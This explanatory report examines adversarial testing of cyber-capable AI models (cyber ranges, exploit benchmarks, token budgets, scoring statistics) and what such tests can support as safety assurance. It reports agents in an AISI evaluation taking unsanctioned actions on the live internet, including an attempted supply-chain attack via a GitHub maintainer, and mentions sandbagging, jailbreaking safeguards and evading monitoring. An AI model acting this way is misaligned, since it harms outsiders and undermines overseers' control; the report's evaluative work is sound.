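# Adversarial evaluation of AI cyber capabilities, and whether it can support assurance

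## What is adversarial evaluation of cyber-capable AI, and what does assurance ask of it?

Adversarial evaluation of cyber-capable AI tests for the worst a model could do. Evaluators have the model attack computer systems under controlled conditions, or they try to defeat the safeguards around it. The companies that build these models consult the results when deciding whether to release one, to whom, and with what restrictions. Governments consult them when advising others. Both would like to use the results for assurance, meaning justified confidence that a model will not cause severe harm in a stated use. How far the tests can justify that confidence is an open question.

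In November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran an adversarial evaluation in which a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra tried to break into a simulated company network. AISI is a government body that tests the most advanced models, often before release. The model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login credentials, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Its goal was the scrambled password, or hash, of the administrator account in the fictional company's research division. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers had planted no route to that goal. GPT-6.2 Astra reached it in all 12 runs and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The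 older GPT-5.6 Sol never reached it. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Decisions about access to a model depend on results like these. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, around the time of AISI's runs, and rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The cyber capability of GPT-6 Astra had already led the company to isolate that model more strictly, encrypt stored copies of it and monitor its sessions, as Campus Technology reported in *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). In response to the November test, the UK's National Cyber Security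 Centre (NCSC) told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. A test that understates a model's ability can lead to the release of a dangerous system with too little protection, while overstating it deprives defenders of a useful tool.

### The vocabulary of a test

A model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an *agent* when software around it, called the *scaffold*, lets it act. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the loop repeats until the model reaches its goal or uses up its *token budget*. This budget caps the text the model may process in one attempt, counted in tokens (words or fragments of words). According to Help Net Security, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens over 15.4 hours and cost $168.

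A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow. An *exploit* is the working code or procedure that takes advantage of the flaw. Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are separate skills, and the evaluation company Irregular lists them separately in its *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* among the abilities it thinks AI systems need testing on. Some tests measure only one of the two. For example, one benchmark in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) supplies the vulnerability and measures only whether the model can build a complete exploit.

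A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it, so no patch exists. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic claimed that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, some decades old. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and offered it to technology vendors to find and fix such flaws, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

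Every test also has a *scope*, meaning the machines, accounts and methods that its designers permit. The scope distinguishes attacks the evaluators ordered from attacks they did not. In the November test, the scope did not extend beyond the simulated network, which AISI had named Zero Energy, and AISI kept internet access off.

### Capability, conduct and safeguards

Zero Energy tested *capability*, meaning what a model can do when someone directs it and nothing blocks it, so AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards. We therefore cannot infer from the result how GPT-6.2 Astra responds when a member of the public asks it to break into a company. Because the internet was off, we can also infer very little about whether the model would go beyond its instructions and access other people's machines.

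A model's *conduct* is what it does without being asked, and AISI learned about this partly by accident. In July 2026, according to its *Incident Report*, it ran a routine cyber evaluation with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. Its technical paper, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 chose a supply-chain attack, which targets a system through software it depends on. The agent created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and contacted the maintainer of an open-source project. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm, but the agents' task was to solve a puzzle and nobody had told them to involve outsiders. AISI has since tested for this behaviour deliberately. In September it reported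 on its blog that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

*Safeguards* are the refusals, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring and access limits meant to prevent a model's abilities from being used for harm. To test them, testers act as determined users and look for a way past them, called a jailbreak. In February 2026, AISI introduced a technique that automates this search and generates jailbreaks that work against the best-defended systems.

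All of this counts as adversarial because the evaluator is looking for the worst case rather than the typical one, but the adversary differs between tests. In a capability test, the model plays the attacker, and the evaluator gives it good tools and a large budget. In a safeguard test, a human, or a program built by one, attacks the model's protections. In a conduct test, the evaluator treats the model as a possible adversary and watches how it behaves when an out-of-scope shortcut would be to its advantage. A survey of ordinary use would be a poor substitute for any of these tests, because attackers don't behave like ordinary users and keep whichever attempt works.

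### Two routes to harm

A capable model could do damage because a person misuses it, or because the model takes a harmful action that nobody authorised. Anthropic cited both dangers on 30 November 2026, when it announced a six-week delay to its latest model, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). To address misuse, Anthropic had paused general release of new models because its misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard it thought more capable models required. To address unauthorised actions, it had limited its own employees' use of a model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

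Evidence about misuse can be of very little use for assessing unauthorised action, and vice versa. Misuse requires a person who wants to do harm, so what matters is how much the model adds to what that person could already do, whether the safeguards stop them, and whether they can get access to the model. If a model still refuses harmful requests after weeks of expert attack, that is good evidence about misuse. It does little to rule out unauthorised action, where there may be no harmful request to refuse. In AISI's July incident, the instruction was legitimate and the problem was how the agents pursued it. To assess unauthorised action, a developer needs evidence about how the model behaves during permitted work, and about whether monitoring would catch a bad action in time to stop it. The developer also needs this evidence earlier, because a model can act out of bounds during the tests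 meant to inform the release decision, whereas members of the public can misuse it only once they have access.

If a model could not break into anything, both routes would be closed, and there would be no need to test how well its refusals hold. Once a model can break into systems, evidence of that capability doesn't show whether its safeguards work or how it will behave, so the developer has to make the case for each separately.

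### Claims, arguments and the trouble with "cannot"

Assurance consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument connecting them. Suppose a developer claims that the public can use a model, with its safeguards on, without giving criminals a materially better chance of breaking into defended company networks. Test scores are evidence. The argument has to show that the test tasks resemble the attacks in question, that the evaluators brought out the model's full ability, that the version they tested is the version on sale, and that the safeguards will hold against the people likely to attack them. Anyone who doubts the conclusion should be able to find the step they reject. The claim, evidence and argument written out together form a *safety case*, which AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe within a particular training or deployment context.

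People tend to skip the argument that connects test results to risk. In October 2024, AISI warned in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that evaluators cannot turn results into risk assessments without a detailed account of how a measured ability would lead to harm. AISI also thought the science was too young for independent evaluation to certify a system as safe, and described a test as a "snapshot" of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities.

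Part of the difficulty is logical. A model can do X if there is some combination of prompt, tools, budget and luck in which it does X, so one verified success proves the capability. No number of failures proves that a model cannot do X, because a combination nobody has tried might still succeed.

Failures are weak evidence even about the setup that produced them. If a model's true chance of success per run is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance that it fails all of *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten runs in a row about 35% of the time. To rule out a success rate above *p* with 95% confidence, evaluators need roughly 3/*p* runs with no successes, or about 300 runs for a rate of one in a hundred. At that rate, an attacker who made a thousand attempts would succeed about ten times on average. The calculation applies only to the scaffold and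 budget tested.

AISI's experience with a range called Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, shows the problem in practice. Mythos Preview could not complete it, AISI reported in April 2026 in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the range's ordinary office-computing sections. That caution paid off quickly. A newer checkpoint of the same model (a later saved version) completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, as AISI went on to report in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

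Successes also need careful reading, because each one proves only that the models succeeded under the conditions of the test. On Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first compromising the outward-facing machines. The 23 successful runs therefore show that the two Astra models could take over the research domain from that privileged position, but not that they could have got in from outside. The network also had no human defenders, and the NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The finding is solid within those limits, and better tools or larger budgets could only add to it. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post reported in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

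Evaluation can sometimes support a claim that a model is unable to cause a particular harm. A model that fails beginner exercises even with generous help is very unlikely to take over a corporate network, and AISI reports that in 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. This confidence comes from the gap between what the model managed and what the harm requires, and that gap is much smaller for the strongest models of late 2026.

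The same asymmetry applies to tests of safeguards and conduct. One working jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, but a month without one is much weaker evidence that the safeguard works. When it revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI conceded that the absence of observed failures in its tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) does not establish reliability across settings.

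### Why every result has a date

A test result describes one version of a model, in one setup, on one date. Performance can change a great deal between versions, even without a new model release. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the first Mythos Preview checkpoint that AISI tested succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer one succeeded in 6 of 10. Results also depend on the token budget. AISI caps its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. On its cyber ranges it allows up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. Tools also change after release, when outsiders build better scaffolds for a model that evaluators have already approved.

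The price of an attempt also varies widely between models. A 100-million-token range attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They are weaker than the leading closed systems, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Among the most capable models, the median cost of solving Zero Energy fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with its successor.

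An assurance claim can therefore expire even if the model it describes doesn't change. In April 2025, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa concluded in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* that, based on Google DeepMind's early tests, the models then available were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities in isolation. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it didn't cover later models, and twelve months later AISI was testing a newer one, Mythos Preview.

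The tests have become outdated almost as quickly as the claims. AISI began in 2023 by questioning models in chat, then moved on to capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), self-contained hacking puzzles that a model solves by retrieving a hidden string. No model could complete the expert-level CTFs before April 2025; a year later Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, February 2025) had already described the institute's shift away from public CTFs, which lacked realism and complexity and poorly represented defensive monitoring. Flynn and colleagues, whose own benchmark had 50 challenges covering the whole course of an attack, also criticised existing evaluations for often overlooking how attackers hide and keep their access. AISI turned to cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attack takes many linked steps across several machines. In April 2026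 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones. AISI then built harder ranges, and a model solved the hardest, Zero Energy, the first time AISI used it.

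## How are the tests built, run and scored?

Evaluators still use older kinds of cyber test alongside newer ones. These tests differ mainly in how closely the task resembles a real attack. More realistic tasks are harder to run the same way twice and harder to score.

### Questions and puzzles

The least realistic test is a set of questions about computer security, often multiple-choice. The model scores a point for each correct answer. Testing of language models in this field began with multiple-choice questions, according to Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*. They are cheap to run and easy to mark, but the model doesn't operate a computer, so it may be able to explain how attackers steal passwords without being able to steal one.

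Capture-the-flag tasks require the model to find a hidden string. It receives a short description, a set of tools and access to something with a flaw, such as a website or an encrypted file. It succeeds if it submits the correct string, which a program can check.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024), two government institutes, tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release and published their procedure in detail. US AISI used Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 CTFs that Stanford researchers took from four professional hacking competitions. The model worked on an isolated Linux system with standard security tools, including one that translates compiled programs back into a readable form. An attempt ended when the model submitted the flag or sent 100 messages. Each model made ten attempts at each task.

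Across those 400 attempts, o1 succeeded 35% of the time, which evaluators call its Pass@1 rate. It solved 18 tasks, or 45%, at least once in ten tries, which is its Pass@10 rate. Pass@10 is closer to an attacker's situation when the attacker can easily check whether an attempt worked and try again.

o1's average success rate of 35% per attempt is surprisingly close to the 45% of tasks it solved at least once in ten attempts. If it had had a 35% chance on every task, ten attempts would have been enough to solve almost all 40 at least once. Instead, it succeeded in nearly four out of five attempts at the 18 tasks it could solve and never solved the other 22, so most of its failures were not due to bad luck.

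A flag count doesn't show whether a puzzle resembled real work, so specialists from the American institute, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency also read the records of the attempts. They gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the tasks were, and on the model's strengths and limitations.

Another weakness of public tasks is that their solutions may be online, and the model may have seen them in training. Irregular keeps its short tasks private to limit this memorisation, as it explains in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. AISI also uses private tasks, which made up 32 of the 47 in its half of the o1 test.

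By April 2026 AISI had a suite of 95 narrow tasks at four difficulty levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Two companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, helped build the advanced tasks, which include analysing disguised malware and writing exploits for memory flaws. The leading models have solved all the basic tasks since at least February 2026, so only the upper levels still show differences between them.

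AISI has published two different expert-level scores for Claude Mythos Preview. It reported 73% in its April post on the model. At the end of that month it compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and The Decoder reported scores of 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder did not explain why the Mythos score was lower. A switch to the newer Mythos checkpoint probably doesn't explain it, because that checkpoint was stronger and the comparison still used the older one's result on The Last Ones. AISI may have changed the set of tasks or run the model again.

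Whatever the cause, the difference probably amounts to a few runs. AISI ran each expert task five times per model. The four percentages in the later comparison all fit a set of 21 tasks, which would mean 105 runs per model, with 72 successes for Mythos Preview and 75 for GPT-5.5. If that inferred number of tasks is right, a score of 73% would mean 77 successes, five more than Mythos Preview's count in the later comparison. The Decoder notes that GPT-5.5's lead, which would be three runs, is within the margin of error.

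Even an expert-level CTF tests one skill in isolation. It is also designed to have a solution. An attacker facing a real system has no such guarantee and may spend weeks on a target with no usable flaw.

### Writing an exploit for a real flaw

Some benchmarks use flaws found in real software instead of invented puzzles. *CyberGym* contains 1,507 such flaws from 188 software projects. The agent receives the code and a written description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. This falls short of an attack, because crashing a program is very different from taking control of it.

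*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests the remaining step, turning an input that triggers a flaw into an exploit that runs code with privileges an attacker should not have. Of its 898 instances, all built from real vulnerabilities, 520 are in ordinary programs and software libraries, 185 are in V8 (the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers), and 193 are in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch, which would reveal the root cause. The agent has two hours to produce the exploit.

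In one of its successes, GPT-5.4 received a five-line script that crashed a developers' version of V8 but caused only a harmless error in the normal version. The agent found a variation that made the normal version read memory it shouldn't, extended this until it could read any part of the program's memory, and then took over the program's execution.

Scoring has two stages. The agent first has to retrieve a flag that it can reach only by running unauthorised code. Then a second AI agent, acting as judge, reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the exploit used the assigned flaw. When the researchers compared two such judges with human reviewers on 58 attempts, one agreed every time and the other, which ran on Claude, agreed on 56.

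Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, but in the second stage the judges accepted only 157 and 120 of these as successes. In the remaining cases the agents had broken in through a different flaw, often one they found while studying the assigned one. The judges' count is better for comparing models on the same task, but the full flag count is at least as important for assessing the threat from attackers, who can use any flaw that works.

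The comparison between the two leading models is also a little uneven. Wang and colleagues obtained the Mythos Preview results in collaboration with Anthropic, using adjusted prompting and only the Claude-based judge. Both of that judge's errors were to accept an exploit for the wrong flaw, so the figure of 157 may be slightly too high.

These counts come from runs with standard software protections switched off. The researchers then repeated the successful tasks with the protections on. One of these protections places programs at random locations in memory, which makes it harder for an exploit to find its target. Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Older models failed nearly all the tasks they had completed without the protections.

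Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, so 157 successes do not amount to a 17% success rate on solvable problems. The researchers know only that between 239 and 898 instances are solvable, because all their experiments together solved 239. Some failures also had little to do with skill at writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable, and solved 7 instances, compared with 15 for its predecessor. Each agent had only one attempt per instance, and Mythos Preview was still solving more instances when the researchers extended the time limit to six hours.

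ExploitGym gives the agent the flaw at the start, so it does not test whether the agent can find one. It has no Windows, iPhone or Android targets, and it gives no credit for partial progress.

### One run of The Last Ones

Cyber ranges test whether a model can combine many skills. AISI's range The Last Ones has about 20 machines across four sections of a company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the range's 32 steps.

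At the start of a run, the agent has a foothold on the network but no credentials. It first finds out which machines it can reach and what they are running. It then looks for a weakness that will let it take over one of them, and searches that machine for credentials. It can use these to log in to other machines and reach new parts of the network. It repeats this process until it has reached a protected database and taken over the whole network. AISI's chart of results marks nine milestones in this process.

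*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that models in AISI's cyber tests learn whether they have completed the task but receive no signal of partial progress. The agent has to work out, for example, whether a stolen password is useful. A long run also produces far more text than a model can read at once. In the paper's other tests, which use a nearly identical setup, the scaffold handles this by replacing older parts of the record with a summary that the model writes. The agent can therefore lose a detail it needs later.

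The run ends when the agent reaches the final objective or has used 100 million tokens. Evaluators then score the run by how many of the 32 steps the agent completed.

### Average steps and full completions

AISI reports both the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that completed the range, which can give different impressions. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22 steps and completed the range in 3 of 10 runs. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16 steps and never completed it.

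Most of Mythos's advantage over Opus came from the three runs it completed in full. Its ten runs averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total. The three full completions account for 96 of these, which leaves about 124 for the seven failed runs, or roughly 18 each. That is only slightly more than the average Opus run.

The average is more useful while models are still failing, because in a count of full completions, a run that fails at the last step counts the same as one that fails at the first. Before Mythos Preview, every model had zero full completions, so only the average could distinguish models that were getting close from those stuck at the start. However, the steps are not equally difficult or harmful, so an average of 22 does not mean that an attacker would achieve two-thirds of the damage. A full completion is easier to interpret, because it means the model took over this network without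 human help once it was inside.

| Model | AISI's report (2026) | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 April | 2 of 10 | not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Both GPT-5.5 results come from AISI. Its first announcement, reported by The Decoder and in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), gave 2 completions in 10 runs. In May AISI reported 3 in 10 without explaining the change, though the same post attributed the improved Mythos result to a newer checkpoint. AISI may have tested a different version of GPT-5.5 too. A caption in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* labels the model on AISI's May chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber",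 but this is weak evidence because AISI's own text says only "GPT-5.5". The difference could also be due to chance in a new set of runs, since ten runs are far too few to distinguish a 20% success rate from a 30% one.

The two Mythos checkpoints also confused the public debate over whether Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5, because people were sometimes talking about different models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that some benchmark results came from the early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. The later version, which Anthropic gave to its partners, was much stronger.

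Models completed Cooling Tower, the seven-step industrial range, later than the 32-step range, so step counts cannot be compared between ranges. GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos checkpoint both got stuck in the office-computing sections.

Both ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network, have no human defenders, and don't penalize the agent for setting off alarms. The Last Ones also contains a chain of weaknesses deliberately built for the agent to find, a feature that AISI dropped in Zero Energy.

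### Real systems with no planted flaw

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* takes a similar step, but with real products instead of a simulated company. Targets include a physical phone, a database and a router, with their normal protections in place wherever the test setup allows. The agent receives a starting position and an objective. For example, it might control a phone app with no special permissions and have to copy a file from the Downloads folder. Irregular does not tell the agent where to look, and a hidden flag appears only if the agent achieves the objective.

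Scoring is much harder when no flaw has been planted. Designers who plant a flaw know that the task has a solution and roughly how difficult it is. For FrontierCyber, Irregular has to predict the difficulty before any model attempts the task, using factors such as how closely other researchers have already examined the code and how many flaws an attacker would probably need to combine. It sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite tiers, then compares these predictions with the models' results.

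Irregular also records partial progress, sometimes by setting traps. For example, a phone's browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are installed, so the evaluators install an app with a distinctive name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably extracted information from a part of the phone it shouldn't be able to access. Experts review attempts that automatic checks can't settle.

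The targets also change, because manufacturers fix flaws. Once a flaw is public, a model can look it up or recall it from training instead of discovering it. Irregular therefore keeps dated snapshots of the benchmark, and treats two models' results as comparable only if it tests both on the same snapshot at the same time. Some challenges deliberately use old software with a known flaw. These measure the ability to write an exploit, not to discover a flaw, and Irregular labels them separately.

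### Irregular's test of GPT-6 Astra

Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber and two other suites. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges in a snapshot of FrontierCyber, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the same 226.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
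| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Success did not fall consistently from one tier to the next, as it should have if the predictions of difficulty were accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three tiers, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The boundary between Medium and Hard is evidently a poor guide to which challenges are difficult for these models. The overall rise from 34 to 86 is a more reliable finding because it doesn't depend on the tiers.

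The Elite tier result should be treated with some caution for the same reason. Both models scored zero, which is good evidence that these challenges were beyond them in this setup. But Irregular doesn't know in advance whether a particular challenge can be solved, so some of the targets may have been impossible for anyone to break into from the given starting position.

The successes are easier to interpret. GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days. One, in a widely used database system, let it run commands with the privileges of the database server. It also found a flaw in a browser's JavaScript component and wrote a working exploit for it. Irregular switched off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines malicious code, in that challenge, so a complete attack on an ordinary browser would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

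The second suite, CyScenarioBench, consists of ten long attack scenarios in which the model has to plan, adapt and recover from mistakes. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once, and its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The third suite consists of 22 shorter Atomic Challenges in three areas. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time in simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and every time in vulnerability research and exploitation, compared with 85%. These two areas therefore can't measure any further improvement. The third area is evasion, in which Irregular requires the model to carry out a task while avoiding detection by monitoring software. The two models scored almost the same there, at 52% and 51%. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once, so the two it never solved must both have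 been evasion challenges.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Irregular describes OpenAI and Anthropic as partners that use its tests, and in its article on GPT-6 Astra it thanks OpenAI for the company's commitment to testing. Working with developers gives an evaluator access to models that it might not otherwise get. Keeping the tasks private prevents models from memorising them, but it also means other researchers can't repeat the test. Despite its ties to OpenAI, Irregular concluded that offensive use of GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

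### Assessment by experts

Experts can also assess a model more freely, choosing what to try next based on what they have just seen. The Decoder reported that XBOW, an offensive security company, had ten experts test Mythos Preview. Depending on the test, the model received source code, access to a running system, or both. XBOW measured part of the model's performance on its own benchmarks. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it also had the source code.

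The experts also rated abilities that are hard to measure with a flag. They thought Mythos Preview was excellent at finding flaws in web applications, but only fair at working out which threats a system faces. They thought it was mediocre at judging whether a command was safe to run, and described it as "Technically right, practically wrong" on that task.

This kind of assessment can reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to build a test for. However, another team might choose different targets and reach different conclusions, so it is a poor way to track small changes from one model to the next.

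XBOW's team also found that what a model is given at the start can affect its performance in ways that test designers might not expect. Mythos Preview did worse without access to the running system than without access to the code, even when the flaw was entirely in the code.

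## How much of a model's ability does a test bring out?

Access to a running copy of the target is one of many conditions that can raise or lower a model's score. *Elicitation* means trying to find the conditions that bring out a model's full ability. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) gives examples, from carefully written prompts to external tools.

Evaluators can bring out more of a model's ability in five main ways. They can allow more tokens per attempt, or more attempts. They can improve the scaffold, for example by adding security tools or a better way to keep notes. They can train the model further on hacking tasks. And they can switch off the developer's filters, as AISI did for Zero Energy, because a model that refuses a task fails it even if it has the ability to do it.

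Neglecting any of these usually makes the model look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is. A low score doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill, ran out of tokens, refused, or underperformed on purpose. A bigger token budget wouldn't fix deliberate underperformance. An attacker with a better setup may then draw out abilities the developer didn't know the model had.

### The study by AISI and Irregular

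Until late 2025, evaluators had good reason to keep token budgets small. Agents lost track of what they had tried and recovered badly from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI and Irregular tested whether this was still true, and AISI published the results in March 2026 in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private cyber tasks on models released before November 2025 and models released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used scaffolds that condensed the older parts of a long record.

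Success rates kept rising as the token budgets grew, and rose more for the newer models. AISI concluded that recent models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks remained unsolved at 10 million tokens, but at least one model solved each of them by 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded these tasks as beyond the models' ability.

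Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That could take it past a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.6 doublings, so the model gains about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, gaining another 25 points would take 25 times the budget again, or 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

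Individual runs were still cheap, averaging about $10 at AISI's 50-million-token limit and never exceeding $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. But repeating them adds up. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, and the evaluator would have to pay again for every new model or scaffold.

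AISI acknowledges that the study's samples were large enough to show the upward trend but too small to give precise success rates, and that the model's contribution is hard to separate from the scaffold's. Successes on Irregular's hardest private tasks had already risen from almost none to a significant number when it combined newer models with better scaffolding. AISI thinks the model matters, because older models gained less from large budgets even with the same type of scaffold.

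### Capability as a curve

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) argues that evaluators should report a curve of success against token budget instead of a single score. Evaluators can produce the whole curve from one set of runs by giving every attempt the largest budget, recording how many tokens each had used when it succeeded, and counting how many would have succeeded under any smaller limit.

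The follow-up also helps explain why the curves keep rising. AISI took 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, and found the cheapest successful run for each. The tokens needed followed a power law:

tokens ≈ *c* × (human time)^*α*

Here human time is how long a skilled person would take, *c* is a constant, and the exponent *α* is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore excludes the longest tasks first, and in cybersecurity these include the extended attacks that evaluators most want to know about.

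AISI summarises the trend by saying that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. These figures are very loose. They imply roughly a million-fold increase from a minute to a week, but a 40-hour week is only 2,400 times as long as a minute. Token use would rise 2,400-fold if it grew in proportion to task length (an exponent of 1), and only about 230-fold with an exponent of 0.7. Results also vary a lot around the trend, and AISI has tested it only on cyber and software tasks.

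A test with a small token budget can greatly understate a model's ability. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour cyber range, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. Under the 2.5-million-token cap that AISI uses for its shorter tasks, even Mythos Preview would have failed every attempt.

Running more attempts doesn't always make up for making each one shorter. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens each use as many tokens as one attempt of 100 million, but on AISI's evidence none of the ten would complete The Last Ones. McFadyen and colleagues studied this trade-off on TerminalBench, a set of tasks done by typing commands into a computer. Splitting a total of 10 million tokens into ten attempts raised average success from 65.7% to 72.0%. With much smaller totals, one long attempt did better, because each of the ten short attempts ran out of tokens too early. They didn't make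 this comparison on cyber tasks.

The budget also strongly affects a model's *time horizon*, which AISI defines here as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the leading models' horizon was about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The budget also affects estimates of how fast horizons are doubling.

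Raising the budget 20-fold lengthened the longest horizon about 7-fold. If tokens had been the only constraint, the power law predicts it would have grown at least 20-fold, so lack of skill probably also limited the models.

Newer models generally gain more from a large budget, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate the newest models' ability the most. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. An evaluator who cares about one particular attack therefore can't assume that the latest model is the best at it.

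### When a score is only a lower bound

If the success rate is still rising when the evaluator stops, the final score is a lower bound, since some of the unfinished runs would probably have succeeded with more tokens. The curve doesn't show how much higher the score would go.

McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as having levelled off if, over the last doubling of the token budget, it rose at a rate of less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this test, all ten models were still improving on AISI's 71 puzzle tasks at 50 million tokens.

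This test can detect very small gains. One percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens is only about 0.3 points per doubling. Each model has 355 runs, five on each of 71 tasks, so its curve counts as rising if just two runs succeed between 25 million and 50 million tokens. The result is good evidence that the scores were lower bounds, but not that they were far below what the models could do. The 8% of tasks that models solved only after 10 million tokens is better evidence that small budgets miss a substantial amount of what models can do.

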